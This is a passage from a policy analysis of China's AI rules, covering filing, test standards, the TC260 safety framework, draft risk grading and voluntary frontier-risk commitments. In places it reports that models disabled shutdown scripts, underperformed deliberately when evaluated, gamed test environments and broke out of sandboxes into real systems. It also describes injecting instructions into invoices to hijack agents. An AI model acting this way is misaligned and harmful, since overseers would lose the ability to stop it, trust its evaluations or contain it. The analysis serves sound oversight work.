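Article 17 requires filing only from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from 2018 CAC rules, where it covers forums, chat groups, livestreams and other services that let the public express opinions or could move people to act together. Regulators apply it to general chatbots, but it probably doesn't cover a tool that turns floor plans into pictures of furnished rooms.

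The CAC originally proposed a wider duty. Its April 2023 draft, available in translation from AGORA as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, would have required every provider to submit a security assessment before serving the public.

For a company that wants to launch a chatbot, the process works roughly like this:

1. The company assesses the service itself or pays an outside firm to do so, normally using the methods in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025.
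2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office. The file usually includes the assessment report, a list of blocked keywords, the test questions, the rules for people who annotate training data, and the user agreement.
3. Provincial officials check the file, may test the service themselves, and pass it on to the central CAC.
4. If the central CAC accepts the file, it adds the service to a public list, and the company can launch.
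5. The company updates its filing when the service changes. Inspectors can ask where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

A business that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed can usually complete a simpler registration with the provincial office.

Under Chinese law, filing is formally a notification, but in practice it works much like an approval. The CAC can send a file back with questions for as long as it likes, and a company that launched anyway would risk an order to suspend the service. By April 2025, 346 generative AI services had filed, according to *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Hogue-Spears, 2026).

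### What the national standard tests

GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, shows what the authorities look for in a filing. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a full translation, includes the standard's appendices on risks and testing methods. The 31 types of risk fall into five groups:

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum test questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
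| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical or mental health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers | 20 |

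The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the provider examines a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" material, which mainly means the first four groups of risk, the provider may not use the source. The provider checks again after collecting the data, then filters the remaining data. To test the filtering, assessors manually check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. They also run software over at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that portion must be clean.

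The provider must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and moral risks in the first group, and at least 100 for each type of discrimination.

To test the model's answers, the provider writes at least 2,000 questions and updates them monthly. The minimums in the table account for 1,130 of these questions, three quarters of which concern the first two groups. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, read the answers, and check whether at least 90 percent are free of all 31 risks. They repeat the test with software. The pass mark applies to the model's original output, so a provider can't meet it just by adding a filter between the model and the user.

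The 90 percent rule leaves a large gap, because a model can pass while failing every question on a particular risk. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on terrorism, and a model answers all 50 dangerously and the rest safely. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 terrorism questions, so the model would score about 97.5 percent and pass easily. It would usually pass even if it failed every question on three risks of that size.

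A separate test covers refusals. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it shouldn't, and assessors sample at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first kind and no more than 5 percent of the second. The questions it should answer include ones on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. The 5 percent limit is sensible because without it a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything political.

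One clause looks more like the EU's approach to risky uses. If a service is for critical infrastructure, medical information, psychological counselling, financial information or a few other sensitive purposes, the provider must add protection that fits the risk. The standard doesn't specify how much protection is enough.

### The dangerous capabilities it leaves out

None of the 31 risks is about helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out a cyberattack, or escaping human control. Some answers on these subjects might still count as promoting terrorism, endangering national security or breaking another law. An assessor could therefore ask about nerve agents, but the standard doesn't require it.

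Adding a few such questions would solve only part of the problem, because the tests examine individual outputs and many of the worst dangers come from what a model can do over many steps. An AI agent could break into a hospital's computer system without producing a sentence that a censor would object to. To find out whether a model can do this, testers have to give it tools and a target, and the standard includes no such exercise.

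The standard requires some security measures: providers must look for backdoors, guard against malicious inputs, keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users, and reassess the model after important updates. These requirements mostly protect the service from attackers and don't measure how useful the model would be to them.

The omission is a little surprising, because TC260's technical document of February 2024, on which the standard is based, did mention these dangers. Its introduction told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the risk that generative AI could be used to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document set no tests for these risks, and the introduction to the 2025 standard leaves the passage out.

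### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

Chinese officials have been more explicit about loss of control when writing about AI agents. On 8 May 2026, the CAC issued guidelines on agents with the state planning commission and the industry ministry, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). A CAC official said that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions can lead to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control, as reported in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026).

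Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over the agent's decisions, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports. For example, if an agent manages a company's payments, staff should be able to halt a transfer and reverse one that has gone wrong.

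The guidelines, which carry out the government's "AI+" policy, also promote agents. The policy aims for more than 70 percent of users to have adopted agents and similar applications by 2027, so officials don't want safety rules to slow their spread.

These guidelines have less legal force than the measures described above. They are "implementation opinions", policy documents that central bodies use to direct later work by officials and industry. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes them as high-level opinions that prepare for regulation. According to *China's first policy framework for AI* (2026), a post on the blog AppSec Adventures, they indicate that filing, testing and certification will be stricter in high-risk sectors such as finance, healthcare and the courts. If that summary is right, future rules for agents will probably depend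 more on where people use an agent than on how capable it is.

The guidelines therefore don't create a frontier tier. They single out systems that act on their own, much as Japan's business guidelines do, and this class includes both simple phone assistants and the most advanced agents.

### The Cybersecurity Law and ethics review

China's most senior legal text on AI is a single article in the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature added in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It directs the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article doesn't require anything of AI developers, but it gives the CAC and other regulators a stronger legal basis for writing detailed rules later.

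Ethics review starts earlier than filing and has more immediate consequences. In spring 2026, ten government departments issued trial measures on the ethics of AI research and development. Latham & Watkins dates them to 20 March, while the Chinese law firm Han Kun reports that the departments published them and put them into effect on 2 April. An organisation whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee and review the work. Some high-risk projects, such as those that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, also need a review by outside experts.

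China's general rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, already require this extra review for the development of three kinds of AI: highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk; systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion.

These rules apply to research itself, so a laboratory can't avoid them by keeping a model in-house. They therefore fill part of the gap that the generative AI measures leave. The rule on autonomous systems is also the nearest thing to a frontier tier in China's binding rules, because autonomy is a capability of sorts.

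This class is not a tier for general-purpose or frontier models, because it depends on the setting and includes narrow systems, such as software that controls an insulin pump. Even the most capable language model could fall outside the class if its developer trained it for general purposes. The model might still need expert review because it can influence public opinion, but the reviewers would then have little reason to ask about cyberattacks. The developer also appoints the committee that does the first review.

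### The Supreme People's Court on chatbots and machines

Chinese courts classify AI in another way. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published a 24-article opinion on AI disputes, its first systematic guidance on the subject. The opinion creates no new law. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that it is a policy document rather than a formal judicial interpretation, but that lower courts will take it very seriously.

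Under the opinion, people who sue over harm from AI generally must prove that the defendant was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. Sun Haoliang, a law professor writing in the newspaper *Legal Daily*, lists what judges should consider, including how the defendant used the AI, how autonomous and transparent it was, how widely it could cause harm, and whether the harm was technically preventable. Judges therefore assess risk case by case, after harm has occurred.

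The opinion instead applies product liability to AI in physical products such as self-driving cars, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault. Judges decide whether a product was defective partly by considering its purpose, its ability to learn on its own and how much control the user had.

Generative AI services are subject to a liability rule borrowed from the rules for internet platforms. Someone defamed by a chatbot can notify the provider, which becomes liable if it doesn't promptly take measures such as stopping the output. Si Yanli, a court official, justified this by saying that providers can't foresee what users will type or review every answer (Lv, 2026, *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*). Users who deliberately prompt a system to produce harmful content can also be liable.

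A company might put the same model into a chat app and a household robot. If the app generates a false criminal record for a teacher, the company can usually avoid paying damages by correcting the error quickly once the teacher complains. But if a defect causes the robot to drop a pan of boiling water on the teacher, the company can't avoid damages by quickly apologizing and updating the software.

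Sun defends the distinction by arguing that generative AI mainly produces information and doesn't directly injure anyone. This argument is reasonable for defamation, but weaker for a chatbot that recommends a fatal drug dose or an agent that shuts down a water pump over the internet. The line between software and machines will probably become harder to draw as agents control more equipment.

The court also gave some protection to open-source developers. According to its newspaper, *People's Court Daily*, someone who provides code modules for free and openly explains their functions and security risks may not be liable for infringement. It isn't clear how far this protects a company that publishes a powerful model's parameters, which aren't code in the ordinary sense.

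### Whether filing is already a release gate

None of these rules defines a frontier tier, but China might not need one if filing already lets the government stop a dangerous model. Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher, argues that it does. He says China has had a "release gate" since 2023, because a company has to assemble evidence the government specifies and can launch only after officials have seen it. The US government, by contrast, had to improvise in June 2026, when it became worried about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5. It first asked for voluntary testing and then barred foreigners from using the model.

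The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already has the staff, the forms and the power to suspend a service, and companies are used to cooperating with it. Baidu launched its chatbot to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the generative AI measures took effect, so the approval process need not take long. California's SB 53 does not require approval before launch.

However, the requirements a service must meet to be approved are almost entirely about content, so a model that is excellent at hacking into power stations could still pass every test in the national standard.

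The duty to file also depends on how a company offers its model. A Chinese laboratory could train a very capable model and at first use it only to write its own software, which Article 2 exempts. It could then sell access only to foreign customers, which the measures don't cover because no one in mainland China is using the service. Next, it could publish the model's parameters, or "weights", for download. It would clearly have to file only once it launched a public chatbot in China, and thousands of people might have copies of the model by then.

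China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to anyone who uses the technology to provide a service, including through a programming interface, but they don't mention publishing model weights. If a Chinese start-up downloads published weights and builds a public chatbot, it has to file. The 2024 technical document gave the original developer some reason to file too, because it directed companies building on someone else's model to choose one that had been filed. The 2025 standard doesn't include this instruction.

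Recent releases support the sceptics. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, an analysis from July 2026, says that Z.ai and Moonshot released the weights of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 without any visible close scrutiny, and that the government doesn't seem to check new models for cyber or biological capabilities. The Straits Times reports that in August, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. By then the weights had been public for weeks, so Chinese regulators could not have recalled them.

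Officials may have scrutinised models out of public view. ChinaTalk notes that developers talk to regulators regularly and would probably seek informal approval before releasing something that might get them into trouble. Such conversations could stop a dangerous release, but they depend on developers recognising the danger and being honest about it. Outsiders also can't tell what officials asked.

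Hogue-Spears accepts that the measures regulate services and exempt internal tools, but he argues that China could easily extend the system. He says the CAC could require companies to disclose advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities, report retraining and new tools, and limit who may use a model. He thinks this would need new standards but no new legal theory.

He is probably right about chatbots and other services that a company runs on its own computers. TC260 could add tests for cyber capabilities to the standard, and the CAC could send back filings without the results. Models that companies use internally or release as weights are harder to cover, because a new standard can't extend the duty to file beyond public services. The CAC and its partner ministries would have to amend the measures or write new ones. They have done this repeatedly since 2022, so the legal obstacle isn't very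 large.

The economic obstacle may be larger. Hogue-Spears points out that open weights have been China's most successful way of winning users abroad. They also have defensive uses. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated the intrusion with GLM 5.2 because more restricted American models were less useful. A check on open weights would have to come before publication, since nobody can recall them afterwards, and it would slow the releases that have made Chinese models popular.

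## China's safety framework and its draft five-level grading standard

Chinese officials have written at length about dangers that filing does not cover, including AI cyberattacks and loss of control. The fullest account is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which the standards committee TC260 published on 14 September 2026. It sorts AI risks into types, recommends responses and sets out principles for ranking the risks. Two months earlier, TC260 had published a draft national standard for grading AI applications on five levels.

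Neither text is binding. The framework is a committee document, and the standard was still a draft in early December 2026. But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guided work on the framework, and the official release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the CAC's technical support centre among the drafters. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing companies, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

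### Inherent, application and derivative risks

The framework divides risks by where they come from. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, application risks from the way people use it, and derivative risks from its wider effects on society. For a model that writes software, an inherent risk is that an attacker tampers with its training data so that it inserts security holes. An application risk is that a criminal uses the model to break into a bank, and a derivative risk is that thousands of junior programmers lose their jobs.

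The inherent risks cover models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. They include made-up answers, bias and decisions that nobody can explain. TC260 also compares the weaknesses of closed and open models. Outsiders can't easily audit the safety mechanisms of a closed model. Users of an open model can remove its safety mechanisms, and the developer can't send a fix to every copy.

TC260 also lists a more political inherent risk, complaining that certain countries use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. This threatens China's AI industry more than the people who use AI, and neither the EU's Code of Practice nor California's SB 53 has anything similar.

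The derivative risks include damage to social structures, the environment, culture and ethical norms. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis of the first two versions, gives examples such as job losses, data centres' electricity use, and students losing creativity by relying too much on AI. TC260 also includes in this group the possibility of AI escaping human control.

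### Agents, robots and cyberattacks

Version 3.0 has separate entries for three application risks that grew quickly in 2026.

The first entry covers AI agents. TC260 divides their risks into misuse of identity and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, unsafe use of tools, and corrupted memory. For example, an agent that manages a company's invoices might have more access to the bank account than it needs. A fraudster could hide instructions in an invoice to change the agent's goal, or plant a false account number in its memory to divert the next payment. The framework has a nine-page appendix on managing agent risks, three times as long as its appendix on grading.

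The second entry covers "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Glare or a deliberate attack on a sensor can make a robot misjudge an object's position. An error that would only make a chatbot write a wrong sentence can make a robot injure someone. TC260 also worries about groups of machines. In an automated warehouse, one faulty robot could block others and set off a chain of accidents, even if all the others worked as designed.

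The third entry covers cyberattacks. AI lets people with little expertise carry out complex attacks by describing what they want in ordinary language. Defences that look for known patterns may stop working because AI can keep changing its methods. TC260 adds that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may break the rules, then plan and carry out an attack on a system that nobody asked for, in the worst case causing a widespread incident without warning.

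As evidence for this last concern, TC260 notes that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks.

### Models that evade shutdown or hide their abilities

The most striking passage for a reader interested in frontier models is a short box on unexpected autonomous behaviour. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes three kinds of incident:

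- models that refused to stop when users told them to, and kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script
- models that noticed they were being evaluated, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result
- models that exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, and broke into real systems outside it

The third description closely resembles the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, although TC260 names no company. The committee warns that as models become more autonomous, such behaviour could defeat safety limits, help models avoid human intervention and make evaluations less reliable.

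The last of these problems affects any attempt to regulate AI by capability. If a model hides its abilities during a test, an assessor will underestimate what it can do and may choose precautions that are too weak. A threshold based on training compute avoids this problem because a model can't change how many operations its developer used to train it.

Loss of control appears in all three of the framework's risk groups. TC260 lists models that deceive evaluators or refuse instructions under inherent risks, agents that start cyberattacks under application risks, and AI that escapes human control under derivative risks. One of the framework's five principles is to keep AI under human control through legal rules, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, so technical progress could move faster than people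 can predict or control.

### How seriously officials take loss of control

According to Geopolitechs, versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework already mentioned the possibility that AI could become self-aware and escape human control, and the danger that it could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The main change in version 3.0 is that TC260 also describes what models have reportedly done.

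However, TC260 calls innovation and development its first priority, and only proposes to study common international rules for catastrophic risks. Specialists in China also disagree about how urgent these risks are. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term.

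The concern still seems genuine, since the drafters included officials as well as academics and the passages have become more specific as the evidence has grown. The connection between describing a danger and requiring companies to test for it is weaker. A developer could read in the framework that models can hide their abilities and still file a chatbot without checking whether its own model does so.

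### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

TC260 has published a new version every September, to coincide with the national cybersecurity week.

| Version | Published | Main features | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Inherent and application risks; general countermeasures | Levels of risk; a separate group for derivative risks |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Derivative risks; three grading factors and five levels; principles for trustworthy AI | Separate treatment of agents and embodied AI |
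| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Separate entries for agents, embodied AI and cyberattacks; a framework for managing agents | Binding force, like the earlier versions |

Geopolitechs counts derivative risks as a third group in version 1.0 too, but the table of contents in the English text, SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), lists only inherent and application risks. SESEC is a project that monitors Chinese standards for European organisations. Version 1.0 did discuss some wider effects on society, so the disagreement is mostly about headings.

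Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 of the framework as a declaration and version 2.0 as an instruction manual, because the second gave more than 30 recommendations for different stages of an AI system's life. It suggests that the CAC has used these yearly updates to keep its influence while it was reluctant to issue new binding rules. This analysis predates the rules on AI companions, which show that the CAC is still willing to issue binding rules.

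### The three grading factors

The framework's second principle is to grade risks by factors such as:

- the application scenario, meaning where and for what purpose people use the AI
- its level of intelligence
- the scale of its use

Risk controls should then match the grade. The phrase "such as" allows for other factors, and the principle doesn't specify how much weight each factor should get.

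All three factors affect how much harm a system can do. A translation program is more dangerous in an operating theatre than in a souvenir shop. A program that can send emails and spend money can do more damage than one that only drafts text. A mistake that would affect one clinic becomes a much bigger problem if every hospital in a province uses the same software.

According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 1.0 introduced only the idea of grading, and version 2.0 added the three factors and five levels of risk. SESEC translates these levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 again has an appendix of grading principles.

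State media have presented grading as a main theme of version 3.0. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that the new version puts more emphasis than earlier ones on sorting and ranking risks, and on matching the response to the level of risk. In a longer version of his interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen argues that safety measures should become stricter when developers discover a higher risk and looser when the risk is lower, so that regulation doesn't settle on a fixed compromise between safety and innovation.

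### The draft standard of July 2026

According to Mok (2026), TC260's secretariat issued a draft of *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* on 15 July 2026, before version 3.0 of the framework came out. The draft develops the grading principles in version 2.0 into a more precise method, which developers and operators of AI applications would use to grade their products themselves.

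China Briefing describes the method, which works roughly like this:

1. The company classifies the application by its scenario (such as finance or education), its task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously) and its intelligence, which includes both capability and autonomy.
2. It identifies the risks, using lists in an appendix to the draft.
3. It judges how likely each risk is and how severe the effects would be.
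4. It assigns one of five levels. Where the results differ, the highest and strictest one prevails.
5. It repeats the assessment as the application changes.

The appendix covers five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. These domains classify risks mainly by what the AI could harm, whereas the framework's three groups classify them by where they originate. For instance, poisoned training data is always an inherent risk in the framework, but under the draft it could be a physical risk in a self-driving car and a cognitive one in a news app.

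Scale of use is one of the framework's three grading factors but not one of the draft's three aspects of classification. An assessor can probably consider it when judging severity, because a failure that affects more people does more harm, but the final standard would be clearer if this were explicit.

The deadline for comments was probably 13 September 2026, although China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* both give it as 13 September 2027. China Briefing suggests that the unusually long consultation shows that TC260 expects a lot of input from industry. But the 2026 date is exactly 60 days after the draft came out, and TC260 also gave the public exactly 60 days to comment on another batch of draft standards in August, according to USITO's *Call for Comments* (2026), a notice from an association of American technology companies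 in China. If the deadline was in 2026, the consultation has closed and TC260 could finish the standard much sooner than a 2027 deadline would suggest.

### Grading a hospital's triage tool

Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool for its emergency department that reads each new patient's symptoms and medical history and suggests how urgently a doctor should see them. A nurse makes the final decision. The scenario is healthcare and the task is decision support. The tool has a moderate level of intelligence, because it can interpret complicated records but can't act on its own.

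An assessor might grade its risks as follows:

| Domain | What could go wrong | Likelihood | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker disables the tool, and nurses have to work without it | Low | Moderate | General |
| Information | The tool reveals one patient's records to another | Low | Moderate | General |
| Physical world | The tool mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, and the patient dies waiting | Moderate | Very high | Major |
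| Cognition and derivative risks | Nurses stop thinking for themselves and accept every suggestion | High | Moderate | Relatively serious |
| Ethics | The tool underestimates the symptoms of women or ethnic minorities | Moderate | High | Relatively serious |

These levels are illustrative, and another assessor could defend different ones. Under the draft's rule, the whole application would be "major", the fourth of the five levels, because that is the strictest result in the table. If the levels are numbered from 1 to 5, the calculation is:

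overall level = max(2, 2, 4, 3, 3) = 4

An average would be 2.8, which rounds to "relatively serious". Averaging makes no sense here because the low risk of a data leak would partly cancel out the danger to a patient having a heart attack.

The hospital can change the grade by changing the tool's design, even if it keeps the same underlying model. If the tool put patients in the queue automatically, its task would become autonomous control, and no nurse would be there to catch a mistake. An assessor might then raise the physical risk to the highest level, especially if a hundred hospitals used the tool. If the tool only helped patients fill in a form before they saw the nurse, the grade would probably fall.

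### Strengths and weaknesses of the method

Taking the strictest result fixes a flaw in the 2025 standard for generative AI, which lets a model pass even if it fails every test question on terrorism. A company couldn't use good results on copyright to offset a serious danger to life.

The rule also has drawbacks. It ignores how many risks an application has, so one with a single major risk gets the same grade as one with ten. A longer list of risks also makes an assessor more likely to find at least one serious problem. If most applications in hospitals, banks and schools end up at the fourth level, the grades won't help regulators decide where to look first. China Briefing reports that companies had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the CAC by the end of 2025, so officials need a way to set priorities.

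Combining likelihood with severity is also difficult for the dangers that worry people most about frontier models. Nobody has good statistics on how often an AI agent will escape human control. One assessor may give this risk a low level because they think it almost impossible, even though the harm would be enormous, while another may give it the highest level because they consider any chance of catastrophe unacceptable. The state-affiliated think tank reached its medium-to-low priority by roughly the first line of reasoning. The strictest-result rule doesn't settle this disagreement, because it applies only after someone has graded each risk.

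China Briefing advises companies to design their products with a target level in mind, since changing a live product to lower its grade costs much more. This could make products safer if companies add human checks or limit what an agent can do. But they could also describe an autonomous system as "decision support" because an employee clicks to approve whatever it recommends.

Outside assessors would help only if they were fairly independent. Specialist firms reportedly charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to help a company with a generative AI filing, and China Briefing expects the grading standard to create more of this work. Firms that depend on repeat business may hesitate to give clients bad news. Spot checks by regulators are probably the most important part of the approach that Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the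 framework, described to 央广网. The approach also includes self-assessment and third-party verification.

Even so, a common method would improve on Japan's guidelines, which let each organisation decide what its own risk levels mean. Two Chinese hospitals could still grade the same triage tool differently, but they would have to use the same five levels and the same lists of risks. A regulator could then ask them to explain why their grades differed.

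### Guides for healthcare, finance and other sectors

TC260 is also writing guides to AI in particular fields. In January 2026 it published draft general principles for the security of AI applications. The many organisations drafting them include information centres under the health and education ministries, as well as companies that will have to apply the guidance, such as two of the largest state-owned banks, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group.

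A draft ethics guide followed in April. It is for developers, service providers and users, and public authorities may also refer to it, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). China Briefing dates the companion guide on ethics to May.

In June, TC260 published draft guides for healthcare and education. Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) reports that the healthcare draft requires physicians to remain the decision-makers. A diagnostic system would therefore stay in the decision-support category, however accurate it was. The requirement would also be a strong reason not to let the triage tool order the emergency department's queue by itself.

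The following month, TC260 called for participants to draft security documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. Finance and healthcare would be unsurprising in the EU's list of high-risk uses, but that list has no general category for broadcasters. Chinese regulators care more than the EU's do about how AI might affect public opinion, which is why they chose broadcasting and why the draft grading standard has a domain for cognition.

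China Briefing predicts that the grading standard will connect these documents by giving every sector the same method, to which each can add its own requirements. For example, a bank might use the standard to place its loan-approval system at the fourth level, then use the finance document to find out what kind of human review a system at that level needs. The plan is plausible, but TC260 has not yet finished the standard, and the practice guides are only advice.

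### L1 to L4 grades for AI devices

A separate series of Chinese national documents, GB/Z 177-2026, grades the intelligence of AI devices from L1 to L4. These are not risk levels, though they are easy to mistake for them. The code "GB/Z" marks a guidance document, which companies don't have to follow.

The series has a reference framework, general requirements and parts for different products. GMT8 Press' *The release of artificial intelligence terminal intelligence grading standards* reports that the first product parts cover seven categories: smartphones, computers, televisions, glasses, car cabins, speakers and headphones. These grades rank products by intelligence, whereas TC260's draft ranks applications by potential harm.

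A product can have a high intelligence grade and a low risk grade, or the reverse. Headphones that understand context, translate a conversation and anticipate what their owner wants might deserve a high intelligence grade, but they can't do much harm. A simple voice assistant in a car could have a lower intelligence grade and still cause a crash by distracting the driver. The device grades are probably most useful to shoppers and to manufacturers, who can advertise a higher grade, whereas a company would usually want a lower grade under TC260's draft.

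### Whether level of intelligence creates a model tier

The framework and the draft standard both take an AI system's capability into account, so they come closer than China's service rules to singling out frontier models. But neither defines a class of models, so they don't meet the first part of the test for a general-purpose or frontier tier.

The draft grades applications, and level of intelligence is only one factor in the grade. As with the Japanese government's test for its own projects, an application that uses a weak model to control a chemical reactor would get a higher grade than one that uses a leading model to write a hospital's canteen menus.

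A developer could also train an extremely capable model and have nothing to grade under the draft. If it published the weights and left others to build products with them, the draft's method would apply to each product separately. The model's own dangers, such as the ability to find weaknesses in software, would count only when somebody assessed a particular use, and criminals would not assess theirs.

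The 2023 measures on generative AI exempt tools that a company doesn't offer to the public, but the draft may cover them. It is for anyone who develops or operates an AI application, and China Briefing mentions no exemption for internal use. A laboratory that used an unreleased model as a coding agent could therefore grade that agent. This would be useful because internal agents may be the first to have new and dangerous abilities.

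TC260 does not draw a line between frontier models and others. It lists deceiving evaluators and carrying out a long cyberattack as risks that models may present, and its guidelines for model and algorithm developers are similarly broad. Someone could still read the list as an implicit capability tier, because arguably only the most advanced models can do these things.

China could end up with something close to a frontier tier if the final standard let a high level of intelligence lead to a high grade by itself. Under the strictest-result rule, every application of a frontier model would then get a high grade. This would be a clumsy tier, because it would burden harmless products such as the canteen menus. China Briefing's account doesn't suggest that the draft works this way, because the company uses intelligence to classify an application and likelihood and severity to grade it.

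### Whether any duties follow from a grade

The draft standard describes how companies should work out a grade but attaches no new duties to the higher levels. A company that rated its product "extraordinarily major" wouldn't have to get a licence, notify the CAC or delay the launch because of that rating. It would still have to follow existing laws, such as the privacy law and the rules on generative AI.

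The framework goes slightly further, because its second principle calls for measures that match the grade. Advice can count as a duty under the second part of the test, so a future version that recommended stronger precautions at each higher level would create a tier. That tier would cover risky applications, like the EU's high-risk category, and wouldn't require anything of a developer merely for training a powerful model.

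Courts may give autonomy more legal weight than the grading system does. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the official commentary on the Supreme People's Court's opinion gives developers and providers a higher duty of care, relative to users, when their AI is more autonomous. A judge looking for evidence of what a careful company would have done might well consult the framework. If an agent disabled its own shutdown script and damaged a customer's system, its developer would struggle to argue in court that this was unforeseeable.

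Grades could become binding fairly easily. China Briefing suggests that regulators might later require stricter filing, assessments or licences for applications at the more serious levels. The 2023 measures already provide for managing generative AI by category and grade, so the CAC could apply the finished standard under them before China passes its planned AI law. It could, for example, require an independent security test for every public service at the fourth level or above. If the hospital offered its triage tool to the public, it would then have to take the tool's grade seriously.

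## Voluntary frontier-risk commitments and testing in China

The most detailed Chinese instructions for handling a dangerous model come from outside the government, in the voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the framework in July 2025 and released version 2.0 in July 2026.

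### Yellow lines and red lines

The framework builds on the idea of red and yellow lines in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). The paper is named after the principle that safety should advance as fast as capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to one. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing. The paper presents yellow lines as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's, under which a company strengthens its precautions as its models become more capable.

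Version 2.0 sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes one of the original biological red lines, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To judge how close a model is to such a line, testers use benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills. A high score is concerning, but it doesn't prove that a novice could use the model to make a virus.

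The results place a model in one of three zones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains the zones and adapts them to models with downloadable weights. Concordia AI wrote this companion guide with Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), which develops the GLM models.

| Zone | General response | Response for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
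| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and require authorisation | Release in stages, limit access to approved users, or keep the model on the developer's servers while considering release |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

If a model is good enough at finding security holes in software to cross the yellow line for cyberattacks, its developer could check customers' identities, filter their requests and watch for signs of an attack. If the model crosses the red line, the developer should hold it back. But the developer decides which zone the model is in and does not have to send its test results to a regulator.

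### Lower limits for open weights

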